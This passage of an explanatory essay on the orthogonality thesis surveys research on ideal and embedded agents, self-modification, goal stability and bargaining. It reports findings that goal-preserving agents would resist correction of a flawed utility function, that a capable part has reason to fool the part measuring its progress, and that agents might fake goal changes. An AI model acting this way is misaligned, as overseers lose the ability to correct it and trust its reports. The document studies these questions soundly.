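The last gap matters for the independence of goals and intelligence. AIXI's limit on surprises holds for every series of actions, and so for every goal. Joint AIXI has to predict its own actions too, and they depend on its goal. If Joint AIXI's utility function is constant and it breaks ties by pressing the first button, its actions follow a simple pattern, and it learns the copying environment easily. An agent with a more demanding goal might take actions that no program could generate, and the unrepaired predictor has no guarantee for that case. With the repair, agents with any goal eventually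 learn to predict a deterministic world.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

A more ambitious solution is to enlarge the list of hypotheses until it contains the agent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) does this with a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. The oracle answers questions about whether a machine, which may consult the same oracle, will output red with probability greater than $p$. It answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is less. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

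The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine is more likely than not to output red, then outputs red only if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the machine outputs red with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were more than 1/2, red would be the less likely output, so the oracle would always have to answer no, making $q$ equal to 0. If $q$ were less than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes, making $q$ equal to 1. The only consistent value is 1/2, so the oracle answers yes half the time and the machine outputs red half the time.

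The oracle also handles machines that stop producing output, by dividing their missing probability among the possible outputs. Reflective oracles may differ in how they divide it, so a builder has to choose one, much as AIXI's builder has to choose a reference machine.

A version of AIXI whose hypotheses are machines with access to the oracle can itself be one of those machines. Its hypotheses therefore include worlds that contain agents as powerful as it is. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) notes that such an agent needs no special theory of other agents, because they are part of the environment. When such agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

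In the game of matching pennies, two players with opposite goals each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Wyeth and colleagues proved that if both players know the rules and keep learning about each other, their play comes to resemble a near-equilibrium. If they care mainly about the next round, each will show heads about half the time. Both players use the same oracle and consider the same class of strategies, and neither player's goal makes it worse at predicting.

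They also proved that some agents reach near-equilibrium without knowing the game in advance. These agents use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it for a while. The result covers every computable game, and a game specifies each player's rewards, so the goals can be any computable rewards between 0 and 1.

The restriction to computable rewards matters because it avoids an earlier negative result. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that players in games like matching pennies will almost certainly fail to learn to predict each other if a tiny random real number is added to every reward. A rational player is willing to randomise only when both actions have exactly the same value, and the random additions almost always break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because they require a program to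 generate the rewards, and almost no real numbers can be generated by a program. "Any goal" here therefore means any goal with a finite description, though nobody could write the excluded goals into a machine anyway.

These agents still need unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agents automatically know every consequence of their own beliefs, which no embedded agent could. But a program can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, and Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI. The least realistic assumption may be that all the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, though they speculate that it might fit agents that share a culture.

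### Trusting one's future self

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), designed an agent that predicts its own behaviour for a different reason, to avoid AIXI's enormous search. Self-AIXI has one mixture of hypotheses, $\xi$, about its environment and another, $\zeta$, about its own policy. It chooses

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_{a} Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a),$$

where $Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Each choice is at least as good as the behaviour it predicted. The agent learns to expect these improvements from itself, and its later choices build on them. In experiments with approximate versions of both agents, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

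The rule maximises reward, but a builder could have it maximise the expected value of any suitable utility function instead. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's under two conditions, one of which is that the agent's actual policy is among those it considers. They gave no example of a class of policies with this property, but Wyeth and colleagues later used reflective oracles to construct one.

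The other condition concerns situations the agent hasn't been in. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, argues that this condition practically assumes the conclusion, and gives an example of how it can fail. An agent that swims excellently wants to get from one island to the next. Suppose that arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks the probability that it will swim once it is in the water is only 0.4, jumping in is worth 0.4, so it stays put and never discovers that it would have swum. AIXI would plan the whole journey and jump.

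Like a dogmatic prior, the agent's mistaken belief about itself can stop it from pursuing some goals but not others. The belief stops an agent that wants to reach the next island, but wouldn't stop one that only wants to get wet.

Returning to AIXI's kind of planning would remove this problem but bring back another. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. It treats its future actions as things to decide, so it never learns to predict that they will go wrong. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn from experience that it misbehaves in those rooms. Wyeth tried to prove that such an agent does nearly as well as possible if it trusts itself enough, but has since marked the proof as broken.

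### Playing against a copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines joint prediction with a list of hypotheses that includes the agent. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both actions and percepts, and the agent updates its beliefs on both. The framework requires the agent to give every finite history a nonzero probability, to avoid dividing zero by zero. Including one universe in which everything happens at random ensures this.

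These agents can cooperate where AIXI would not. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats the copy's choice as unaffected by its own will defect, because it gets more by defecting whatever the copy does.

An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice. If $q$ is the probability that the two choices match, the expected value of cooperating is $3q$ and that of defecting is $q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q$, so the agent cooperates if $q$ is greater than 5/7. When it is certain that it faces an exact copy, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

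In this framework, a builder can choose any function of the agent's percepts as the reward. If the percepts include both players' payoffs, for example, she could reward the agent for their total. The agent would then cooperate whatever it believed about the copy, since cooperating gives a total of 6 or 5 and defecting gives 5 or 2. But because the reward depends only on percepts, a builder who wants diamonds still has the problem of turning that goal into a score for what the agent sees.

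*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* doesn't count Self-AIXI as embedded. Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about the environment only on percepts, so it learns nothing from its own decision about what a copy will do. Wyeth thinks this difference from the paper's own agent is smaller than it looks. With a reflective oracle, each of the two agents gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other does, so with enough experience either can learn what the other assumed at the start. Both views seem right. The difference still matters in a single round against a copy, where the agent has no experience to learn from and its starting assumptions determine the outcome.

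Including the agent in its own world model also makes goals and predictions less separate than they are in AIXI. An embedded agent predicts its own actions, which depend on its goal. If a builder gives it a new goal after a year, its self-model will still describe the old agent. If it has a copy and the builder changes the goal of only one of them, its evidence that they choose alike will be out of date. The design is still goal-agnostic at the start, because the builder could have used the same prior and planning procedure for any goal, but the agent has some relearning to do if its goal changes later.

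The framework remains an idealisation. Its universal agents weigh every computable universe, which no computer could do, and their histories still alternate between actions and percepts, as Alexei's do.

### An agent that its world computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further and remove the boundary. In their model, the agent is a string of bits in the world's memory, and the world does all its computing. The world can also alter or destroy it. The builder chooses only the initial string $\pi_1$, which can be at most $l$ bits long. After that, the laws of the world, $\rho$, determine what the relevant part of memory will contain at each step, and the value of the agent is

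$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the content of that memory at step $t$, $u$ is a utility function with values from 0 to 1, and $\gamma_t$ discounts later steps. The best agent is the initial string with the highest value.

Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart", and scores 1 for every step on which the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy the heart, so the best agent may have to learn to avoid them. A builder could instead score the agent by how many cells are on in the entire grid, without changing the laws of the world.

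The utility function can be chosen as freely as in AIXI. There are only finitely many strings of up to $l$ bits, so at least one is best for any given utility function. The best string need not be intelligent, because for some goals even it may perform very poorly. Orseau and Ring also note that the utility function need not appear anywhere in the agent. A string might protect its heart very well without containing anything that represents a heart.

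An environment that can read its agents' code can treat them differently based on that code. Orseau and Ring observe that for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. More realistically, a company might inspect its machines and delete any that want paperclips for their own sake, while keeping those that make paperclips for pay.

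In such a world, having the goal is a handicap beyond the difficulty of making paperclips, and the strong form of the orthogonality thesis denies that goals carry any such extra handicap. A dualistic agent can't have this problem, because its environment receives only its actions. The weak form is unaffected, since it requires only that a paperclip-maker be possible, not that it do well in every world.

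The model leaves the puzzles of self-reference to whoever chooses the string. Demski and Garrabrant object that this takes a sort of superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside, while an agent inside the world can't step outside it to think about how to think. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The designer would also have to know $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring admit that people know far too little about the universe to write it down.

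### Goals too large to hold

Emmy's size suggests a more direct objection to the orthogonality thesis. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat, but it can't want a good job, because it has no concept of a job. A cleverer animal could have that goal. But every embedded agent is smaller than its world and has to compress what it knows, so some goals will always be too large for it to represent.

The objection is correct about most goals in the mathematical sense. With two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step, there are about a million histories of ten steps. A goal could label each history good or bad in any way, and writing down an arbitrary set of labels takes one bit per history. For histories of twenty steps, that is about a trillion bits, and an agent with less memory can't store most of these goals.

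But almost all of them are lists without any pattern, unlike the goals in the debate. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is about the whole universe, yet it fits in one sentence. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than its world might know the exact laws of physics and still be unable to work out most of their consequences. They also note that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which describe tables and chairs instead of particles. To want paperclips, Emmy needs a concept of a paperclip but not a map of every atom.

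The limit on the lists comes from tractability. Bostrom acknowledged from the start that a simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and Yudkowsky's version of the thesis covers only goals that an agent could make progress on. A superintelligence working for pay would also have to learn what was on the list before it could do the job.

One possible advantage of the paid agent is that its employer could keep the list and answer questions about it. An unpaid agent could get the same benefit by storing its list on a warehouse full of disks and consulting them when necessary. But part of its goal would then be outside the agent, where other people could alter it. If someone did, the agent would need some way to tell the forged list from the original.

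## Would the agent keep the goal it was given?

An agent that can access its own hardware could rewrite its own goal. If intelligent agents always gave up certain goals once they could, the orthogonality thesis would hold for those goals only briefly.

Yudkowsky argues that agents would normally keep their goals. Suppose Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered, is offered a pill that he knows will make him want to kill. He refuses it because he expects that he would go on to murder people, which is bad by his present values. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become a protector of living things, because its future self would make fewer paperclips. The argument works for good and bad goals alike, as long as the agent can foresee what its changed self would do and judges the result by its present goal.

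### Three ways to judge a changed self

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. It can choose any utility function at any time, which is more freedom than a real agent would have.

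Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Everitt and his co-authors compare three ways:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]\\
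\text{Ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V$ is the value of everything that follows, calculated in the same way. The present utility function is $u_t$, and $u_{t+1}$ is the one the agent has just chosen. The present policy is $\pi$, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy the agent will follow after the change.

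Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, so that a score of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agent averages 0.6 per step when it tries to win and 0.1 when it doesn't care which moves it makes. It can enter the command along with an ordinary good move.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
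| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent scores the future with the utility function it will have by then, which gives every position a 1. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will keep playing to win whatever it types, so it expects the command to make no difference. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees that it will stop trying to win after the command. It expects 0.6 from the present move and 0.1 from each of the nine later ones, for a total of 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5.

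AIXI is an ignorant agent, meaning that its equation assumes it will still pick the action with the best score at every later step. Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed to stand outside their environment typically make this mistake. AIXI therefore has no incentive to change its goal, but it might do so by accident, just as it might keep walking into a room where radiation scrambles its memory.

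The hedonistic agent eagerly gives up chess, but it isn't a counterexample to the Gandhi argument, because chess was never its goal. It wants to be in a state that it will then rate highly, and it keeps that goal throughout. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) discuss a similar agent in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*. That agent has an internal gauge of its progress and discovers that it can set the gauge directly. They conclude that its designers were wrong about its goal, which had always been a high reading on the gauge.

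Everitt and his co-authors proved that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. The agent gives every percept some probability, so a successor policy that would act badly after some percept lowers the expected score, and an optimal agent won't choose it. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster, or change what it would do in situations it will never reach.

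Bill Hibbard proved a weaker result in 2012. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) presents it, an optimal agent will not modify itself if it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt and his co-authors point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, since they see no improvement in changing. Their own theorem holds however the agent breaks ties.

The theorem covers any utility function that discounts later steps and scores each step between 0 and 1 based on the agent's outward actions and percepts. It therefore applies to an agent that maximizes discounted paperclips and to one that minimizes them. It does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports the score, as the agents with a delusion box did, because tampering changes the agent's percepts but not its goal.

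Keeping a goal can cause problems. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning. The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do. Without that knowledge, an agent with any goal might slightly misjudge the consequences and accept a successor that is slightly worse by the agent's own standards, and the successor might make a similar mistake.

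### Successors that an agent can trust

Choosing a new utility function from a list is simpler than building a more capable successor. Demski and Garrabrant describe the "tiling" problem, in which an agent tries to make sure its future selves will help with its present goals. The name comes from the way a tile repeats across a floor. In the harder version, the successor is more intelligent than its builder, so the builder can't predict everything the successor will do and has to base its trust on some general property of the successor.

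Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 for agents that rely on logical proof. Suppose a paperclip-maker takes an action only if it can prove that the action won't harm paperclip production, and it wants to build a faster machine that follows the same rule. The faster machine will find proofs that its builder hasn't found, so the builder needs a general guarantee that any action the machine proves harmless is harmless. If both use the same logical system, the builder has to prove that its own system can be trusted.

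Löb's theorem, which also caused the problem with the five- and ten-dollar bills, prevents this. The builder can prove "if my system proves this action harmless, then it is harmless" only for actions that it can already prove harmless. If it could prove the statement for every action, it could prove that every action was harmless, including melting down the factory. The builder could safely trust a machine that used a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

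The obstacle has partial solutions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reviews two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none has powers of proof below a fixed level. It also suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this might mean putting some parts of its code off limits. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and offers two replacements.

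Armstrong noticed in 2013 that agents reasoning with probabilities may avoid the obstacle altogether. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on his observation using updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in.

In one of their examples, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Being disposed to pay is therefore worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = \$45 on average. An ordinary agent will keep its \$10 after seeing heads, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. The rewriting changes how it makes decisions, but it still wants money. An updateless agent pays without being rewritten.

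Demski and colleagues proved that an agent that chooses its whole policy in this way never strictly prefers to modify itself. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. A robot could pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron, then behave as the rewired robot would have. If the world responds only to outward behaviour, the two policies have the same value. Demski and colleagues call this assumption fairness, and think every theorem of this kind needs some version of it, since an environment could otherwise punish agents for staying the same.

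A realistic agent can't choose its whole policy in one enormous calculation, so Demski and his co-authors also considered an agent that chooses one action at a time. This agent may have trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, without remembering the first press. It gets \$10 for two greens, \$5 for two reds, and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability $q$ to its other press being green, then green is worth $10q$ and red is worth $5(1-q)$, so it presses red whenever $q$ is below 1/3. It would then gain by modifying itself. They proved that the agent has no reason to modify itself if such problems don't arise, but they find that assumption too convenient and describe their results as preliminary sketches.

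Yudkowsky observes that all of these designs for reflective agents still allow a "free choice of utility function", and he sees no hint in them that orthogonality is false. He thinks this is significant because the simplest formulas for ideal agents give them no way to modify themselves, so a critic could suppose that self-reflection pushes every agent towards one particular goal. The reflective designs are a long way from practical. The most recent one he mentions, from about 2017, needs computing time that grows roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements it considers. To use this against orthogonality, a critic would again need to explain why only some goals could have an efficient version.

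### Goals about the agent itself

Some goals interfere with intelligence. Armstrong writes that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false", and gives several examples of such goals. Like Bostrom, he excludes an agent that wants to be less intelligent. He also excludes one that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient.

His mathematical example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement for a more intelligent version of itself. Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent system of reasoning that can handle arithmetic, there is a true statement the system can't prove, which is roughly "this system cannot prove this statement". The agent can't prove the Gödel statement for its more intelligent self, because if it could, its more intelligent self could too. Becoming more intelligent doesn't help, since the goal then refers to an even more intelligent version.

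Armstrong therefore limits the thesis to goals that don't refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence and are simple enough for the agent to use, which excludes the huge patternless lists.

The first restriction is broader than it needs to be. For example, the goal of becoming as intelligent as possible is about the agent's own intelligence, but being intelligent helps the agent pursue it. The Gödel agent is also less of an exception than it seems. Armstrong remarks in a footnote that an agent can have a logically impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic, and will look for a contradiction in logic. By that standard, an agent could go on wanting to prove its successor's Gödel statement forever without getting any closer to doing so.

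Yudkowsky allows an exception for goals that specify how an agent must think as well as what it must achieve. His example is making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. An agent that made paperclips because it ultimately valued them would fail at this goal, however many it made.

*Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exception covers every goal about the physical world. A powerful agent is an important part of the world, so its world model has to include the agent. The post divides such an agent into a world model, which is optimized for accurate prediction, and a search function, which looks for actions that score well. If the search function were much more capable than the model, it could corrupt the model to get a better score. If the model were more capable, it could give the search function predictions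 that would come true only because of the actions they led to. The post concludes that a powerful agent needs "don't break the world model" as part of its goal, so it can't have just any goal.

One commenter objects that an agent that wants to do something difficult already has a reason to keep its model accurate, so it doesn't need accuracy as a separate goal. Others object to treating the model and the search function as rival agents with their own aims, since a search function that compares plans by expected paperclips isn't trying to raise a number by any available means.

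The first reply is persuasive for an agent realistic in Everitt's sense. Such an agent would expect to make fewer paperclips with a broken model, so it would reject the plan for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. As the commenter admits, the agent must start with a fairly good model. Even if the post were right, it would weaken the thesis only slightly, because a builder could add the same clause about the world model to almost any goal.

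### Changing a goal to strike a better bargain

An agent might have a good reason to change an ordinary goal if others can see what the goal is. Miller and colleagues give the example of two agents who must agree on how to split \$100 or get nothing. Suppose they would normally take \$50 each. If one of them visibly changes its utility function so that it would hate to receive less than \$80, the other will probably accept \$20. The first agent is then \$30 better off by its original standards.

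But the other agent may have made the same change, in which case both get nothing. Let $p$ be the probability of that. An agent that changes can expect $80(1-p)$ dollars, and an agent that doesn't can expect $50(1-p) + 20p$, since it would have to accept \$20 against an opponent that had changed. Changing is better if $p$ is less than 0.6.

An agent might also change its goals so that others can trust its promises. It might promise to reward Alice for treating it well, but once she has done so, it gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't treat it well. If the agent visibly makes itself hate breaking promises, she can rely on its promise. Pretending to change would be even better for the agent if nobody could tell, so others will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

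Like Gandhi, these agents judge the change by the goal they have now, but they reach a different answer because the change affects how others treat them. The stability theorems exclude this effect by assumption. Hibbard assumed that the environment can't see inside the agent, Everitt and his co-authors assumed that percepts don't depend on self-modifications, and Demski and his co-authors assumed fairness.

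An agent can change its goal in several steps, each reasonable by the goal it has at the time, and end up with a goal that is terrible by its original one. Miller and his co-authors imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting a goal that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful agent that wants thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their mixed goal the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip. The original paperclip maximiser now wants there to be no paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change conditional on never accepting a later one that was worse by its original goal, but such a condition gives its allies less reason to trust it.

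Miller and his co-authors present their examples as violations of the "strong" orthogonality thesis, but they use the word differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong thesis is that more or less any intelligence and any final goal are compatible in *every* environment, and their weak thesis is that more or less any such pair is compatible in *some* environment. Yudkowsky's distinction is about whether having a goal adds any difficulty beyond that of achieving it.

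Their examples refute their strong thesis if "compatible" means that the agent will keep the goal. The examples don't affect their weak thesis, since an agent far more powerful than everyone around it has no need to bargain, or Yudkowsky's weak form, since the paperclip maximiser existed before it changed. They could undermine his strong form, in the same way as the company that deletes machines for wanting paperclips. They also suggest that an agent's intelligence gives an observer some evidence about its goals, because a more intelligent agent would understand bargaining better and so might choose a different utility function. In very competitive surroundings, the pressure to change could leave little of the original goal.

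### How many goals are excluded?

The goals that undermine themselves in every environment are about the agent's own mind, though only some goals about the agent's mind do this. None of the arguments about self-reference rules out a goal about paperclips, diamonds or human happiness. Looking at what goals are about is more useful than counting them. For every stable goal, there is an unstable one that adds an overriding wish to have a different goal by tomorrow, so unstable goals are at least as numerous.

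Which goals bargaining excludes depends on who can see the agent's goal and what they offer or threaten. An agent that gives up paperclips when dealing with some agents might keep paperclips and give up something else when dealing with others. So few goals seem to be excluded for an agent that can foresee the effects of changing itself, provided its goal is hidden from others or it is too powerful to care what they think.

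Yudkowsky reports, with some doubt about the exact wording, that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful agents with limited computing power. Such an agent may have to keep retraining parts of itself, and perhaps it can check the results properly only when its goal is a direct function of what it senses. This idea is unproved, and Christiano doesn't think it is the most likely case. If it were true, the strong form of the thesis would be false, and the unstable goals might include promoting human welfare as well as making paperclips.

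## What does the ideal case show about intelligence and goals in general?

AIXI can be given almost any goal, but nobody can build it, so this matters for real machines only if some argument extends the point to them. Armstrong offered such an argument in 2013, moving from two impossible agents to agents that could exist in our universe.

### From an ideal agent to a real one

The argument has six steps:

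1. For any goal that someone can measure, there could be a reward signal that pays an agent for achieving it. AIXI maximises whatever reward signal it receives, and no other agent does so better.
2. The same is true of a Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that can calculate the future from the laws of physics. If the demon sat outside the universe and advised an obedient agent inside it, the pair would pursue the agent's goal as well as anything could.
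3. In theory, therefore, an extremely intelligent agent could have more or less any goal.
4. An agent with unlimited resources could design a machine that fits into our world and pursues the same goal as effectively as possible.
5. The machine is possible even if its designer isn't.
6. Highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal could therefore exist in the real world.

The fourth step extends the argument from ideal agents to real ones. In one sense this step can't fail, because a computer with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many possible starting states. A designer with unlimited computing power could simulate them all and pick the one that led to the most paperclips. But for some goals, even the best machine might do poorly. If the goal were to make the hash of the universe's quantum state equal 0, it would achieve almost nothing.

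The designer also wants paperclips, and would build a machine that cared only about music if it happened to make more of them than a machine that wanted paperclips. The step therefore needs a further reason to think that, for ordinary goals, the best real machine would be highly capable and would have the goal itself.

Armstrong supports it by listing what anyone who rejects the conclusion has to believe. There must be some goal G for which all of these are true:

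- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
- A highly motivated human society would fail to design one, even with a million years and huge resources.
- A highly motivated human society could not achieve G by its own efforts.
- No alien society could do so either.
- No training with rewards could produce a highly efficient agent with goal G.
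- No evolutionary pressure could produce one.

He acknowledges that the later claims follow from the first, so the seven claims aren't separate pieces of evidence. The claim about human societies is the most useful, because we know something about what people can do when they have a strong enough reason. A society that expected a fortune for every paperclip would make a great many. Such a society has limited computing power and is part of the world it acts on, so it is much closer to a real machine than AIXI is.

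A critic could object that this society wants the fortune, not the paperclips. Armstrong answers by building the incentive into the AI itself. A person held at gunpoint will work hard at whatever the gunman demands, and is no less intelligent for it. Similarly, an AI could contain a simple part that measures progress towards G and a capable part whose overriding goal is to survive. If the simple part can erase the capable part for failing, the whole system will work towards G.

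This solution depends on the simple part's measurements, and the capable part has a reason to fool the simple part, just as AIXI has a reason to seize control of its reward. Armstrong sets aside the problems of measuring a goal, so his argument doesn't establish that a machine could pursue diamonds instead of the appearance of diamonds. The demon is a better starting point for such goals than AIXI because it knows the laws of one universe, so its builder would have to define a diamond only in that universe, not in every computable one.

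He also gives an argument that doesn't rely on an ideal designer. Suppose somebody builds an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Somebody else could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then take the action that best achieved G. If superintelligence were possible only with certain goals, nobody could build an oracle that could be used this way.

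The combined system separates predictions from goals, as AIXI does, but uses a predictor that might really exist. It could still be less capable than a superintelligence that did its own planning, because it would consider only the actions that its human-level part proposed.

Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build. He distinguishes two ways it might fail for them. Under "convergence", every superintelligence that people designed would end up with one of a small set of goals, even if its designers knew about the problem and did everything they could to prevent it. He finds this very unlikely. Under "incompleteness", there would be large categories of goals that no superintelligence of human design could have. Christiano's suggestion that only some goals can remain stable in powerful agents would be an example. Armstrong admits that his argument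 is weaker against incompleteness.

### What must every mind want?

Yudkowsky uses ideal agents more directly, as counterexamples to the claim that any rational agent must have certain values. As an example of this claim, Armstrong cites the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that all agents must respect each other's rights to freedom and well-being. But an ideal planner whose utility function counts paperclips will choose the policy with the highest expected number of paperclips, whatever that does to other agents. If "all agents" includes this planner, Gewirth's claim is false.

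The claim that intelligence leads to good values is about every possible mind, so the ideal planner counts against it even though nobody could build one. Anyone defending a version of the claim has to name something that real agents have and the ideal planner lacks, then explain why it would lead to good values. Limited computing power and the ability to modify oneself are the obvious candidates, but no known argument shows that either would do so.

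The counterexample conflicts with what Yudkowsky calls universalist moral internalism, the view that knowing what is right motivates anyone who knows it, by the definition of "right". He notes that philosophers now usually use "moral internalism" for the weaker view that a person who calls an action right is saying, among other things, that it motivates *them*. This weaker view is compatible with the existence of a paperclip maximiser.

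A universalist internalist could reply that the ideal planner doesn't know what is right, so it can't show that such knowledge fails to motivate. The planner might learn to predict every word that a philosopher will write about cruelty, but on this reply, that isn't the same as understanding morality. Its hypotheses predict percepts, so if a moral truth makes no difference to any percept, the planner can't learn it.

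Yudkowsky points out that this lack of understanding doesn't make the planner less capable. It predicts human behaviour as well as any other agent could, and it can still build Dyson spheres. So anyone who gives this reply can keep the connection between moral knowledge and motivation, but has to give up the connection between intelligence and moral knowledge. Someone who expects a machine to become good by becoming more intelligent needs both connections.

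He adds that a paperclip maximiser only has to answer questions of fact, such as how many paperclips a given action would produce. It never considers which goals are justified, so it doesn't disagree with humans about morality, and its existence wouldn't be evidence that morality is relative or that paperclips matter as much as people. Someone who believes in objective moral truths can accept that an ideal planner would ignore them.

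In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) sets out three conditions that must hold for morality to restrain a superintelligent machine. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and any such agent that learns it must act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and Häggström doubts that they all hold, but he doesn't rule it out.

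If AIXI and related agents count as sufficiently intelligent, the Tall Order is false, because they can have opposite goals and can't all be acting on the true morality. A defender could restrict the claim to agents that also resemble humans in some other way. The ideal case wouldn't refute that version, but the defender would have to show that every highly capable machine must resemble humans in that way.

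Even if the Tall Order were true, it might not protect humanity. Suppose the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are probably not the most efficient way to produce it, so a perfectly moral machine might replace us with something that feels more pleasure from the same amount of matter. Bostrom discusses this possibility and suggests a compromise in which the machine uses almost all of the accessible universe to produce pleasure but leaves the Milky Way to humans.

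Häggström admits that one of his arguments is somewhat circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that protecting ecosystems was a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that an agent that switched would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is the point in dispute.

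Ideal agents provide examples of stable goals that don't depend on the answer to Lindenfors. A planner's utility function can be part of its definition, and Everitt and his co-authors proved that a realistic agent of the kind they studied would keep acting on its original utility function. Their proof doesn't settle whether a machine that people could build would do the same.

### One kind of intelligence or two?

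In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the orthogonality thesis, even if true, doesn't support the usual case for AI risk. They reconstruct that case from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

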